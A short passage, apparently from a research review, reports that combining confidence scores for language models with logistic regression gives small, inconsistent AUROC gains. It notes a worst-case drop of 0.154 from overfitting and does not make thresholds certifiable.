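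The gains have been smaller with language models. Kotte trained a logistic regression to combine several confidence scores, using labelled outputs that weren't used to set the threshold. The combination raised AUROC in 23 of 34 settings, but the average gain over all 34 was only 0.004. In the worst case, AUROC fell by 0.154 because the weights had overfitted a small dataset. When no individual score yielded a threshold that could be certified, the combination didn't either. These tests used familiar data, so they don't rule out a larger benefit under shift. But it isn't safe to assume one, since adding the hidden-state distance to the other signals increased the number of failures in the tests by Saeed and colleagues.
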